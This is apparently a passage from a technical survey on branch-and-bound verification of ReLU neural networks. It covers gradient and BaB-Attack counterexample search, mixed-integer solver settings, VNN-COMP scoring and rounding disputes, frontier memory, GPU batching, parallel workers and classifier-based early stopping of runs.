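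For property B, the result depends on where the attack starts:

- If *s* is above 0, as it is in half of the square, each step increases x1 and x2 until the attack reaches (2, 2).
- If *s* is between −1 and 0 (22% of the square), both ReLUs output 0. The gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move.
- If *s* is below −1 (28%), the attack moves to (−2, −2) and gets stuck there with a margin of 0.5.

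The probability that ten random starts all fail is only 1 in 1,024. Without gradients, ten random samples would all miss the violating triangle about 92% of the time.

Many verifiers try an attack before they start splitting. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, ERAN in its incomplete mode ran PGD before attempting a proof. Another entrant, OVAL, used MI-FGSM, a gradient attack whose momentum helps it move past poor local minima. A later verifier based on OVAL, described in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), runs MI-FGSM repeatedly on each property with different settings.

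Open subproblems can supply better starting points. After the verifier splits on *a* in the running example, it can start the attack in the half where *a* is active. Any start there with *s* above 0 avoids the flat region and the wrong slope, and leads to (2, 2). α,β-CROWN similarly runs PGD from the solutions that its bound computation produces. The attack may then leave the subproblem it started from, since a counterexample doesn't have to satisfy the split constraints.

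### When a mixed-integer solver can stop

A mixed-integer solver can find counterexamples too. Any solution in which every ReLU's state variable δ is exactly 0 or 1 describes a real run of the network, so it is a counterexample if its margin is 0 or less.

By default, the solver looks for the exact minimum, which takes more work than finding its sign. Suppose it finds the input (2, 1.8) for property B, where the margin is −0.3. This already refutes the property, but the solver would continue until it found −0.5 and proved that no lower value exists. The solver can also waste time on true properties. If the best solution so far has a margin of 2 and the global lower bound is 0.3, the property is proved, but the solver would keep working to close the gap.

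Gurobi has a setting for each case. BestObjStop ends the run once the solver finds a solution at least as good as a chosen value, so setting it to 0 stops the run at the first counterexample. BestBdStop ends the run once the global bound reaches a chosen value, which should be slightly above 0.

The alternative is to add the violation as a constraint and search for any solution, as in Bunel and colleagues' satisfiability formulation. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. This doesn't need the stopping settings, but a solver with no objective to minimise loses a guide to where the margin is low.

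The verifier still has to run the real network on the input the solver returns. The encoding limits a ReLU's output to uδ, where u is the upper bound on the ReLU's input and δ is a binary variable that should be 0 when the ReLU is inactive. By default, Gurobi treats δ as an integer if it is within 0.00001 of one. If u is 10,000 and δ is 0.00001, an inactive ReLU can output 0.1 instead of 0, which may be enough to make a safe input look like a violation.

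### Searching where gradient attacks fail

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed BaB-Attack for cases where attacks find no counterexample and verifiers find no proof. They argue that best-first verifiers build wide, shallow trees, so they are slow to reach the deep subproblems where counterexamples are easiest to identify.

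BaB-Attack first uses a gradient attack to collect near misses, which are allowed inputs with small positive margins. It then runs two searches in parallel.

The first search goes down the tree on GPUs. It expands each chosen subproblem by D levels, bounds the resulting 2^D subproblems together, and picks K of the open ones at random for the next round. It weights each open subproblem by exp(−0.1 × bound), so those with lower bounds are more likely to be picked. This preference can be mild. For the two open siblings in property B, the first pick would be the empty subproblem (bound −3.5) 57% of the time and the one with the counterexample (bound −0.5) 43% of the time.

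A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising subproblems. To reduce the solver's work, BaB-Attack also fixes ReLUs that have the same state in most of the near misses, for example in at least 90% of them. This is a dive that uses failed attacks to choose branches.

The second search runs on CPUs and starts from a single near miss. It keeps most of that input's ReLU states fixed but frees those that vary among the near misses, for example those where at least 30% of the near misses have the less common state. The solver finds the input with the lowest margin under these constraints, and the search adds it to the collection. This search can reach a different combination of ReLU states even if every small step from the near miss would raise the margin.

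BaB-Attack leaves parts of the tree unexplored without proving them safe, so it cannot certify a property. Backtracking would make the search complete, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues expect it to take too much time and memory on networks with many neurons.

The evaluation covered all correctly classified images among 10,000 per network. It began with two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, followed by attempts to prove robustness for the remaining images. The last two columns show in how many of the unresolved cases each method refuted robustness, with a limit of one hour per case.

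| Network | Proved | Refuted by initial attacks | Unresolved | Refuted by Gurobi | Refuted by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, A | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| Digits, B | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, D | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, E | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, F | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

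BaB-Attack refuted 88 of the 3,200 unresolved properties and Gurobi refuted 56. BaB-Attack was also faster. On runs that finished, its average time per network ranged from 36 to 167 seconds, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for Gurobi. But it left more than 97% of the properties unresolved. Many of them may be true, and no attack can refute a true property.

On network B, a version that chose subproblems at random and omitted the second search and the dives found 4 counterexamples. Choosing subproblems by their bounds raised this to 6, and adding the search around near misses raised it to 31. On network A, the same changes raised the count from 8 to 16 and then to 20. The bounds helped on both networks, but on B the near misses helped much more. A verifier that discards its failed attacks may therefore lose better guidance than its exploration order provides.

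Zhang reports in slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that α,β-CROWN now includes BaB-Attack. It is unclear how much the verifier relies on it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the α,β-CROWN team's list of the methods behind its entry, which does not include BaB-Attack. ABONN and Oliva, which came later, keep the rest of the tree and can still produce proofs.

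### How many false properties fall to an initial attack

Competition results, such as those of SuperSimple, which never splits, suggest that a good initial attack finds most known counterexamples. In 2021, the best verifiers refuted 47 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. DNNF, which only runs attacks, refuted 41 with PGD, and random sampling refuted 28.

The number of properties a verifier refutes depends heavily on the quality of its attack. On a set of CIFAR-10 questions in the 2021 competition, OVAL refuted 53 properties and DNNF only two. ERAN refuted 52 of them without proving any, so a better initial attack may have been enough to refute them. In 2025, NNV ran a fixed number of simulations before trying to prove a property. It refuted 354 properties on the regular track, while α,β-CROWN refuted 1,082.

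In the BaB-Attack experiment, much stronger initial attacks, with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, refuted 13,430 properties on the six networks. That was about 99% of the false properties if the only others were the 88 that BaB-Attack refuted, or about 81% if all 3,200 unresolved properties were false. Few verifiers could spend that much computation on every property, so a typical initial attack would probably refute a smaller share.

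How organisers choose the properties also affects these shares. For one 2021 benchmark, they kept only images for which PGD, with 100 steps and five restarts, found no counterexample. No verifier refuted any of the 72 resulting properties, although the best one proved 58. For another, they set ε for each of 30 properties below the value at which a particular gradient attack began to succeed. Five verifiers still refuted two properties each, so that attack had missed some counterexamples.

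### Time for attacks and time for proofs

If the property is true, an initial attack leaves less time for the proof. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, a ten-second attack makes the verifier miss only the proofs that would have finished in the last ten seconds. This is usually worthwhile if the attack finds most counterexamples. With the 20-second limit for sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, the same attack would use half the available time.

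Repeating the attack at every subproblem is harder to justify because a 100-step attack runs the network forwards and backwards 100 times, while testing the relaxation's candidate takes one run. Wang and colleagues optimise each bound for only 20 steps, so such an attack could easily take longer than computing the bound. A reasonable compromise is to test every relaxation candidate but run full attacks on only a few subproblems. The verifier can also use separate hardware. BaB-Attack, for example, runs its second search on CPUs while the GPUs compute bounds.

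A failed attack is some evidence that a property is true, so the verifier could spend less time on further attacks. It shouldn't abandon them, because hundreds of attack restarts had missed all 88 of the counterexamples that BaB-Attack found.

Competition scoring also affects this choice. In 2021, a counterexample earned only one point if random tests or a simple attack could find it, and ten otherwise. By 2025, every correct refutation earned ten points and there was no bonus for speed, so an entrant could get full credit for counterexamples it found without any search.

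### How the competition settles disagreements

The 2021 competition didn't require entrants to submit their counterexamples. When verifiers disagreed, the organisers considered either taking a majority vote or marking a result as wrong only if a single verifier disagreed with all the rest. The choice could affect third place. Under the second method, Marabou had 26 mismatched results and Debona had 14. The organisers acknowledged that the verifier in the minority might have been right, since one valid counterexample refutes any number of "holds" verdicts.

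In 2022, the competition introduced a standard format for counterexamples. Under the 2025 rules, if verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with onnxruntime, a standard program for executing networks, and ignore any output values in the file. A wrong verdict loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the next competition would follow similar procedures.

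Running the network on an input doesn't always settle a dispute over whether it is a counterexample. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to participants, Wu (2025) described inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding can cause this if the margin is very close to 0. For example, the margin might be −0.0000002 on the verifier's GPU and 0.0000003 on the organisers' machine.

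One of the 2025 benchmarks encodes logic puzzles as networks. A valid counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, because the second output must be 0 or less and becomes positive if any input lies between 0 and 1. A tiny rounding error in an input or that output can therefore invalidate a correct solution.

The organisers published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when they ran the network on it, and the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows the regular-track results for every verifier whose count of wrong verdicts differed between the two sets. These counts also include missing counterexamples.

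| Verifier | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance | Proved, no tolerance | Proved, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

The tolerance added 433 wrong verdicts and reduced the number of accepted proofs by the same amount, because when the organisers accept another verifier's borderline counterexample, they reject the "holds" verdicts for that property. The only change in the overall ranking was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

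Both rules can penalise a correct verifier. Without a tolerance, a real violation can fail to reproduce on the organisers' machine. If a tolerance is allowed, an input whose margin is slightly above 0 can count as a violation and overturn a valid proof. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware.

A verifier can reduce the risk from rounding errors by continuing an attack for a few steps after the margin first becomes negative. For property B, the input (1.75, 1.75) has a margin of exactly 0, so the smallest rounding error could change the verdict. The same attack soon reaches (2, 2), where the margin is −0.5, too far from 0 for rounding to change the verdict.

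## Batches, parallel workers and memory

A verifier has to store the whole frontier until it finds a counterexample or closes the last open subproblem. The memory this takes depends on the exploration order and what the verifier keeps for each subproblem.

### How large the frontier gets

A split takes one subproblem out of the frontier and puts two in. Closing a subproblem takes one out. The search starts with one open subproblem, so at any moment

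frontier size = 1 + splits − closed subproblems.

If a search makes 1,000 splits and closes no subproblems, its frontier holds 1,001 subproblems regardless of the order in which it selects nodes. The order affects how soon the search reaches subproblems that close.

Suppose subproblems close only at depth *d*, and all of them close there. Depth-first search reaches that depth after *d* splits, when it holds *d* + 1 subproblems: two at depth *d* and one unexplored sibling at each of the *d* − 1 levels above. It closes the deepest subproblems before splitting any others, so its frontier never gets larger. Breadth-first search must make all 2^*d* − 1 splits above depth *d* before it can close anything, so its frontier grows to 2^*d*. At depth 20, depth-first search holds 21 subproblems and breadth-first search holds 1,048,576.

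Best-first search can use memory much like either breadth-first or depth-first search. If subproblems at the same depth have similar bounds and every split raises them, it works level by level, and its frontier also grows to 2^*d*. If one path keeps the lowest bound, the search goes straight down that path. In the small six-split tree used earlier to compare the orders, best-first search even needs the least memory, with at most two open subproblems at a time, while the other two orders reach three.

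### What each open subproblem stores

The table lists what a verifier might keep for one subproblem at depth 20 in the wide CIFAR-10 network, which has 6,244 ReLUs. It assumes 4-byte numbers, except that a neuron's index and state fit into two bytes.

| Item | Use | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Split history | Defines the subproblem | 40 bytes |
| Lower bound on the margin | Ranks the subproblem | 4 bytes |
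| One multiplier per split | Starting values for the next bound | 80 bytes |
| One slope per ReLU | Starting values for the next bound | up to 25 kB |
| Two bounds per ReLU input | Define the relaxation | 50 kB |

The neuron bounds take the most space, at 2 × 4 × 6,244 = 49,952 bytes per subproblem. For these bounds alone, a depth-20 frontier needs about 52 GB with breadth-first search and about 1 MB with depth-first search. The slopes can raise the breadth-first total to 79 GB. Jaeckle and colleagues use a different bounding method, which has a multiplier for every hidden neuron and can start from the parent's values. Storing these multipliers adds another 25 kB per subproblem.

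With input splits, each subproblem is a smaller input box, defined by two numbers per input. Storing these numbers takes 40 bytes for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and about 25 kB for a CIFAR-10 image.

Many searches never come near these limits. At most half of the subproblems in a binary tree, rounded up, can be open at once. A GPU verifier that Jaeckle and colleagues tested averaged 8,886 subproblems per property on the wide network. A tree of that size has at most about 4,440 open subproblems, with 222 MB of neuron bounds. Memory runs short when the problem is hard and the bounds are quick to compute. The drone-controller search described earlier processed 2.63 billion subproblems in 58 hours, or about 12,600 per second. At that rate, breadth-first search would fill a depth-20 frontier in under three minutes.

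### Bounding many subproblems in one pass

A GPU can apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. All subproblems of a question share the same network weights, so a verifier can put their data into one large array and bound them all in a single pass. Bounding one subproblem at a time would leave most of the GPU idle.

Jaeckle and colleagues compared two verifiers with the same branching rule. One solved a linear program for each subproblem on a CPU, and the other bounded batches of subproblems on a GPU with 500 steps of gradient ascent. Both solved all the medium-difficulty properties of a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Gradient ascent stopped before reaching the best bounds, so the GPU verifier needed 5,293 subproblems per property, compared with 1,409 for the CPU verifier. But it took about 0.016 seconds for each subproblem, compared with 0.98, so the average time per property fell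 from 1,374 seconds to 83. Not all of this speedup comes from batching, because approximate bounds also take less computation than exact ones.

Memory limits the batch as well as the frontier. The largest batches that fitted were 1,600 subproblems for the smaller network, 900 for a deep one and 350 for the wide one. The neuron bounds of 350 subproblems take only 17.5 MB, so the limit must come from temporary data the verifier needs to compute bounds. The number of ReLUs alone doesn't determine the limit, because the deep network has slightly more ReLUs than the wide one and still fits a larger batch. The deep network's largest layer has 2,048 neurons, compared with 4,096 in the wide one.

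Batches also make the exploration order less precise, but the order matters only once the frontier no longer fits into one batch. A batch of 1,600 children comes from 800 parents. If no node closes, the frontier doubles each round and exceeds 800 after ten rounds, when it reaches 1,024. The order therefore first matters in round 11, after 1,023 splits.

If a GPU can bound a full batch of subproblems in the time it takes to bound one, a perfect guide saves no time on a tree of depth 10. In the earlier example, the tree has a single counterexample at one of its 1,024 leaves. A perfect guide working on one subproblem at a time needs 11 bound computations in sequence. A GPU that bounds each level as one batch, starting with the root, also needs 11, although it covers all 2,047 subproblems.

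At depth 20, the order in which subproblems are split matters again. With the perfect guide, the search takes 21 computations, while a batched search that splits 800 subproblems per round may take about 1,320 rounds to cover the tree. Filling each batch with the most promising subproblems could avoid most of those rounds.

### A counterexample in the middle of a batch

Jaeckle and colleagues' parallel loop bounds every child in the batch before it checks whether any yielded a counterexample. If the first of 1,600 children yields one, the verifier still bounds the other 1,599 unnecessarily. The delay is at most one round, but a round can take several seconds when each bound needs hundreds of ascent steps.

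The verifier could shorten the delay by testing candidates during the ascent. Each step already produces an input that minimises the current relaxation, and running the network on a batch of these inputs takes one forward pass. The verifier could also run a gradient attack before bounding the batch, but this would add computation.

If the property is true and the five premises given earlier hold, batching computes no unnecessary bounds. The only inefficiency is that some batches, mainly at the start and end of the search, are too small to fill the GPU.

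### Workers with their own stacks

A verifier can also divide the frontier among CPU cores. VeriNet distributes its work among CPU workers, while α,β-CROWN and OVAL process batches on a GPU (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025, *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*).

In a common design, each worker runs a depth-first search with its own stack, which keeps memory low. Eight workers at depth 20 hold at most 168 open subproblems, or 8.4 MB of neuron bounds. A worker whose stack is empty takes another worker's subproblem, preferably the shallowest, since it probably has the largest subtree.

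When one worker finds a concrete counterexample, it sets a shared stop signal, which the others check between bound computations. The verifier can certify the property only when all the stacks are empty and every worker is idle, because a busy worker may be bounding a subproblem that it will have to split.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, used a shared queue for Marabou instead. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, works as follows:

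1. Divide the question into as many parts as there are processors, and put the parts in the queue with a time limit for each.
2. Each free worker takes a part and runs a complete search on it.
3. If the worker finds a counterexample, the whole run stops. If it proves the part safe, it takes another.
4. If the worker runs out of time, it divides the part into four and returns them to the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long.

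The verifier doesn't need advance information about which parts are hard. This matters because an uneven split leaves workers idle. In an example from the paper, one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces parts that take 150 and 160. Both splits total 310 seconds of work, but two workers finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160.

The drawback is that a worker discards its unfinished search when it times out. Wu and colleagues prove that fewer than a quarter of calls time out when the property is true and each timeout produces four parts. In the simplest case, the calls form a tree in which every timeout has four children, so *t* timeouts give 4*t* + 1 calls. The share of timeouts is then *t*/(4*t* + 1), which is below 1/4.

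The theorem limits the number of wasted calls but not the wasted time. If one call times out after 30 seconds and its four parts then take one second each, only one of the five calls is wasted, but it takes 30 of the 34 seconds.

Marabou has kept this design, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it as a CPU verifier that still runs Split-and-Conquer. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it divides the input ranges by default only when a network has at most ten inputs. It also has a portfolio mode, in which every worker works on the whole problem with a different random seed. If the property is true, each worker has to build a complete proof, so the mode helps only if some seeds lead to much shorter searches than others.

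### When more workers take longer

If a property is true and the five premises hold, two workers can at best halve the time. If the property is false, using two workers can shorten or lengthen the time by a much larger factor.

If the only counterexample in the earlier full tree of depth 10 is at the first leaf of the second half, a single depth-first worker searches the whole first half before reaching it and needs 1,034 visits. If two workers take one half each, the second finds the counterexample in round 11, so doubling the workers makes the search 94 times as fast.

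Suppose the root's children are A and B, with A on top of the stack. A's first child contains a counterexample that the verifier finds on its first visit to that child. B is the top of a full subtree with 1,023 subproblems and no counterexample. A single worker visits the root, A and A's first child, and stops after three visits.

Two workers that share one stack do far worse. They take A and B together in the second round, then put B's children on top of A's. They then process only B's subtree until they reach A's children in round 514. With separate stacks, one worker would go from A to its first child and stop the run in the third round. A GPU that takes batches from a single stack can have the same problem.

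The way a verifier divides the question can also make parallel search worse than a single core. Wu and colleagues gave each version of Marabou one hour per question:

| Networks | Questions | Proved / refuted, 1 core | Proved / refuted, 8 cores, input splits | Proved / refuted, 8 cores, ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 180 | 101 / 40 | 130 / 45 | 125 / 45 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 200 | 141 / 34 | 110 / 34 | 147 / 34 |
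| Digit classifiers | 300 | 140 / 11 | 78 / 19 | 181 / 22 |
| Total | 680 | 382 / 85 | 318 / 98 | 453 / 101 |

With input splits, eight cores solved 416 questions, 51 fewer than one core did. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so halving the range of one input fixes many ReLUs. The other networks have between 128 and 2,048 inputs, so halving the range of one changes very little. Each part is almost as hard as the original question, and the workers repeat nearly the same work. Splitting on ReLUs avoided this, and eight cores then solved 87 more questions than one core did.

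Wu and colleagues also used the workers to simplify a question before the main search. Each worker temporarily fixes one ReLU in the state that looks easier to rule out and searches for two seconds. If it proves that no counterexample has the ReLU in that state, the verifier permanently fixes the ReLU in the other state. These trials are independent, so they parallelise well. Adding them to a version that used the better kind of split for each network raised the number of proofs from 458 to 463 but lowered the number of refutations from 101 to 99.

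A test with larger numbers of workers checked five hard collision-avoidance properties on up to 1,000 cloud workers. The running time kept falling steadily up to more than 100 workers, and levelled off only once runs were down to a few minutes. All five properties were true, so the test doesn't show how the speedup varies for false ones.

### Making a large frontier fit

The simplest remedy is to move open subproblems from the GPU to the computer's main memory. At 10 GB per second, transferring the neuron bounds for a batch of 350 subproblems takes about two milliseconds. But the extra memory allows only a few more levels of depth, because the number of open subproblems can grow exponentially. Each run in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments had 80 GB of GPU memory and 448 GB of main memory. For the wide network, a breadth-first frontier with neuron bounds fits into the GPU memory up to depth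 20 and into the main memory up to depth 23.

Mixed-integer solvers can also store open nodes on disk, which is larger but slower than memory. Gurobi compresses open nodes and writes them to disk once they take up more memory than its NodefileStart setting allows. A best-first verifier that did the same would need to keep in memory only each subproblem's lower bound and location on disk.

Storing less for each subproblem helps more. Keeping only the split histories shrinks the depth-20 breadth-first frontier from 52 GB to 42 MB. De Palma and colleagues store the leaves of one search this way for use in the next. Their verifier computes the hidden neurons' bounds once at the root, then applies each leaf's splits to those shared bounds.

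The drawback is either looser bounds or more computation. Later splits don't tighten the shared bounds from the root, so the search tree may grow. Recomputing all the neuron bounds for each subproblem would avoid this, but took 10 seconds per subproblem on a network of about this size in the clipping experiments described earlier. The verifier also loses the parent's slopes and multipliers, so it has to optimise them from scratch.

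As a compromise, the verifier can store only the bounds that differ from the parent's. The wide network has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. If a split changes the bounds only for the neuron it fixes and for later layers, as in MN-BaB, a split in the second layer requires new bounds for 101 neurons, which take up about 800 bytes instead of 50 kB. A split in the first layer requires new bounds for 2,149 neurons, or about 17 kB. However, the verifier must keep the parent's data until it has finished with every descendant that relies on it.

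Another option is to cap the frontier. When the verifier reaches the cap, it cannot drop an open subproblem, because that subproblem might contain the only counterexample. It can test the whole frontier with a linear program, as Xu and colleagues do at 12,000 subproblems, but this may not close enough subproblems. It can also merge two open siblings back into their parent. This frees one place in the frontier and keeps the proof valid, but the verifier has to repeat the split later.

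Switching to depth-first search at the cap is often a better choice. The verifier then finishes one open subproblem at a time, and the frontier can grow only by the number of levels left below that subproblem. If the property is true and the five premises hold, the switch adds no subproblems. If the property is false, the search may get stuck in a large subtree without a counterexample, and the global lower bound may stop rising.

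Depth-first search needs more memory when it works in batches. If it splits *s* subproblems per round, it can hold about *s*(*d* + 1) open subproblems at depth *d*. On the wide network, a batch of 350 children comes from 175 parents, so the search can hold at most about 3,700 open subproblems at depth 20, and their neuron bounds take up 184 MB. That is 175 times as much as a single stack needs, but still far below 52 GB.

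Splitting several neurons at once gives the GPU enough work from the start. Splitting nine neurons at the root creates 512 subproblems in one round instead of nine rounds. But the frontier grows faster, and if a subproblem on one of the skipped levels would have closed, the verifier has to bound all its descendants at the ninth level instead. As in BMiner, the verifier also has to choose all the neurons in advance.

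### Runs that end without a verdict

In De Palma and colleagues' loop, the verifier checks the elapsed time whenever a bound fails to close a subproblem. If the time limit has passed, it returns an inconclusive answer instead of splitting again. A verifier that checks only between batches can exceed its limit by as much as the time needed to process one batch.

They mention a cap on the number of splits or subproblems as an alternative. A cap makes the result depend less on the machine's speed, but it makes the running time harder to predict.

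A search can also end because it runs out of memory. Competition scores don't show how often this happens, since a timeout, an error and an "unknown" all earn zero points. The difference between running out of memory and running out of time matters to users, because a longer time limit won't help a search that has no memory left to store its frontier.

The closed leaves of an unfinished search remain closed, so a verifier that saves the split histories of the open leaves can resume from there. De Palma and colleagues save leaves for a series of similar questions, where each new question usually allows one more pixel to change. They reuse the splits but bound every leaf again, because a proof for the smaller set of images may not hold for the larger one. Reuse can also be counterproductive, so they discard the leaves when there are more than a threshold number, which they tuned separately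 for each task. They usually discard them after a timeout too, because a search that starts from the same leaves would probably time out again.

De Palma and colleagues, like Elsaleh and colleagues in one of their tasks, look for a set of pixels that determines the network's answer. The usual method tests pixels one by one and adds a pixel to the set if the verifier finds a counterexample or times out. On one CIFAR-10 network with a 60-second limit, this set averaged 461 pixels per image, all included because the verifier reached no verdict. De Palma and colleagues instead keep the undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The average set was almost the same size, at 462 pixels, but the verifier found counterexamples for 210 of them, and the time per image fell from 8,984 seconds to 1,151.

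### Stopping runs that are likely to time out

A run that times out uses its whole time limit and yields no verdict. Kaulen and colleagues tried to recognise such runs early and stop them. Every 10 seconds, a classifier estimates the probability that the verifier will fail to finish within its 600-second limit. If the estimate exceeds 99%, the run stops and returns "unknown", so a wrong prediction can lose a verdict but cannot produce a false one.

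Some of the classifier's inputs describe the question and stay fixed during the run:

- the network's margin on the original image
- the bounds on the margin before any splits
- the smallest margin that the initial attack reached
- the number of undecided ReLUs

The classifier's other inputs change during the search. They include the number of subproblems created and bounded, the share of subproblems the verifier has closed, the depth of the tree and the current global bounds. For GPU verifiers, the classifier also uses the number of batches so far and the time the last one took.

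The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Kaulen and colleagues trained a separate one for each checkpoint, verifier and benchmark. They had 11 benchmarks with between 500 and 980 questions each, mostly about image classifiers for digits and CIFAR-10. Not every verifier could handle all of them. The totals below add up their results for each verifier:

| Verifier | Benchmarks | Solved in full runs | Lost by stopping early | GPU hours, full runs | GPU hours, stopping early |
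|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11 | 5,785 | 17 | 326 | 71 |
| VeriNet | 10 | 4,558 | 18 | 434 | 132 |
| OVAL | 6 | 3,005 | 6 | 313 | 39 |

Kaulen and colleagues report an average saving of 64%, with every combination of verifier and benchmark weighted equally. The saving in total GPU hours is higher, at 77%, because the benchmarks with the most timeouts also had the most time to save. Only 41 of 13,348 solved instances (0.3%) were lost.

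That percentage is small partly because the verifiers solved many questions before the first checkpoint, when the classifier could not stop them. Among solvable questions that ran past it, the classifier wrongly stopped 5% on average. The worst case was VeriNet on a set of CIFAR-10 questions, where the classifier wrongly stopped 53% of such questions and lost eight verdicts. Few questions in that set were solved after more than 10 seconds, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

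Stopping early can also fail when timeouts are rare. On one digit network, α,β-CROWN solved 979 of 980 questions in full runs. Stopping early lost 10 of those verdicts and saved only about 16 minutes.

A user can save more time by accepting less certain predictions. For α,β-CROWN, lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% reduces the total from 71 hours to 49 and raises the number of lost verdicts from 17 to 41. Lowering it further to 50% saves another 14 hours, for a total of 35, but loses another 119 verdicts, for a total of 160, so 90% seems a better compromise for most purposes.

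The most useful inputs for α,β-CROWN were usually the number of subproblems and the global lower bound. Depth and the share of closed subproblems mattered less. The number of undecided ReLUs, which limits the depth of the tree, had little influence, probably because the runs ended long before the search could get that deep. For OVAL, the number of batches and the time per batch were more important, since its batches took much longer late in a run.

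The reported savings exclude the computation needed for training. Kaulen and colleagues ran every question in full and then simulated the early stops. In each test, they trained the classifier on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the other 20%. A user who had to run 800 of 1,000 questions in full to train the classifier, then saved 64% on the remaining 200, would save only about 13% overall. The method saves more overall if a small training set is enough or if the user has many more questions about the same network. Kaulen and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on one network works on another.
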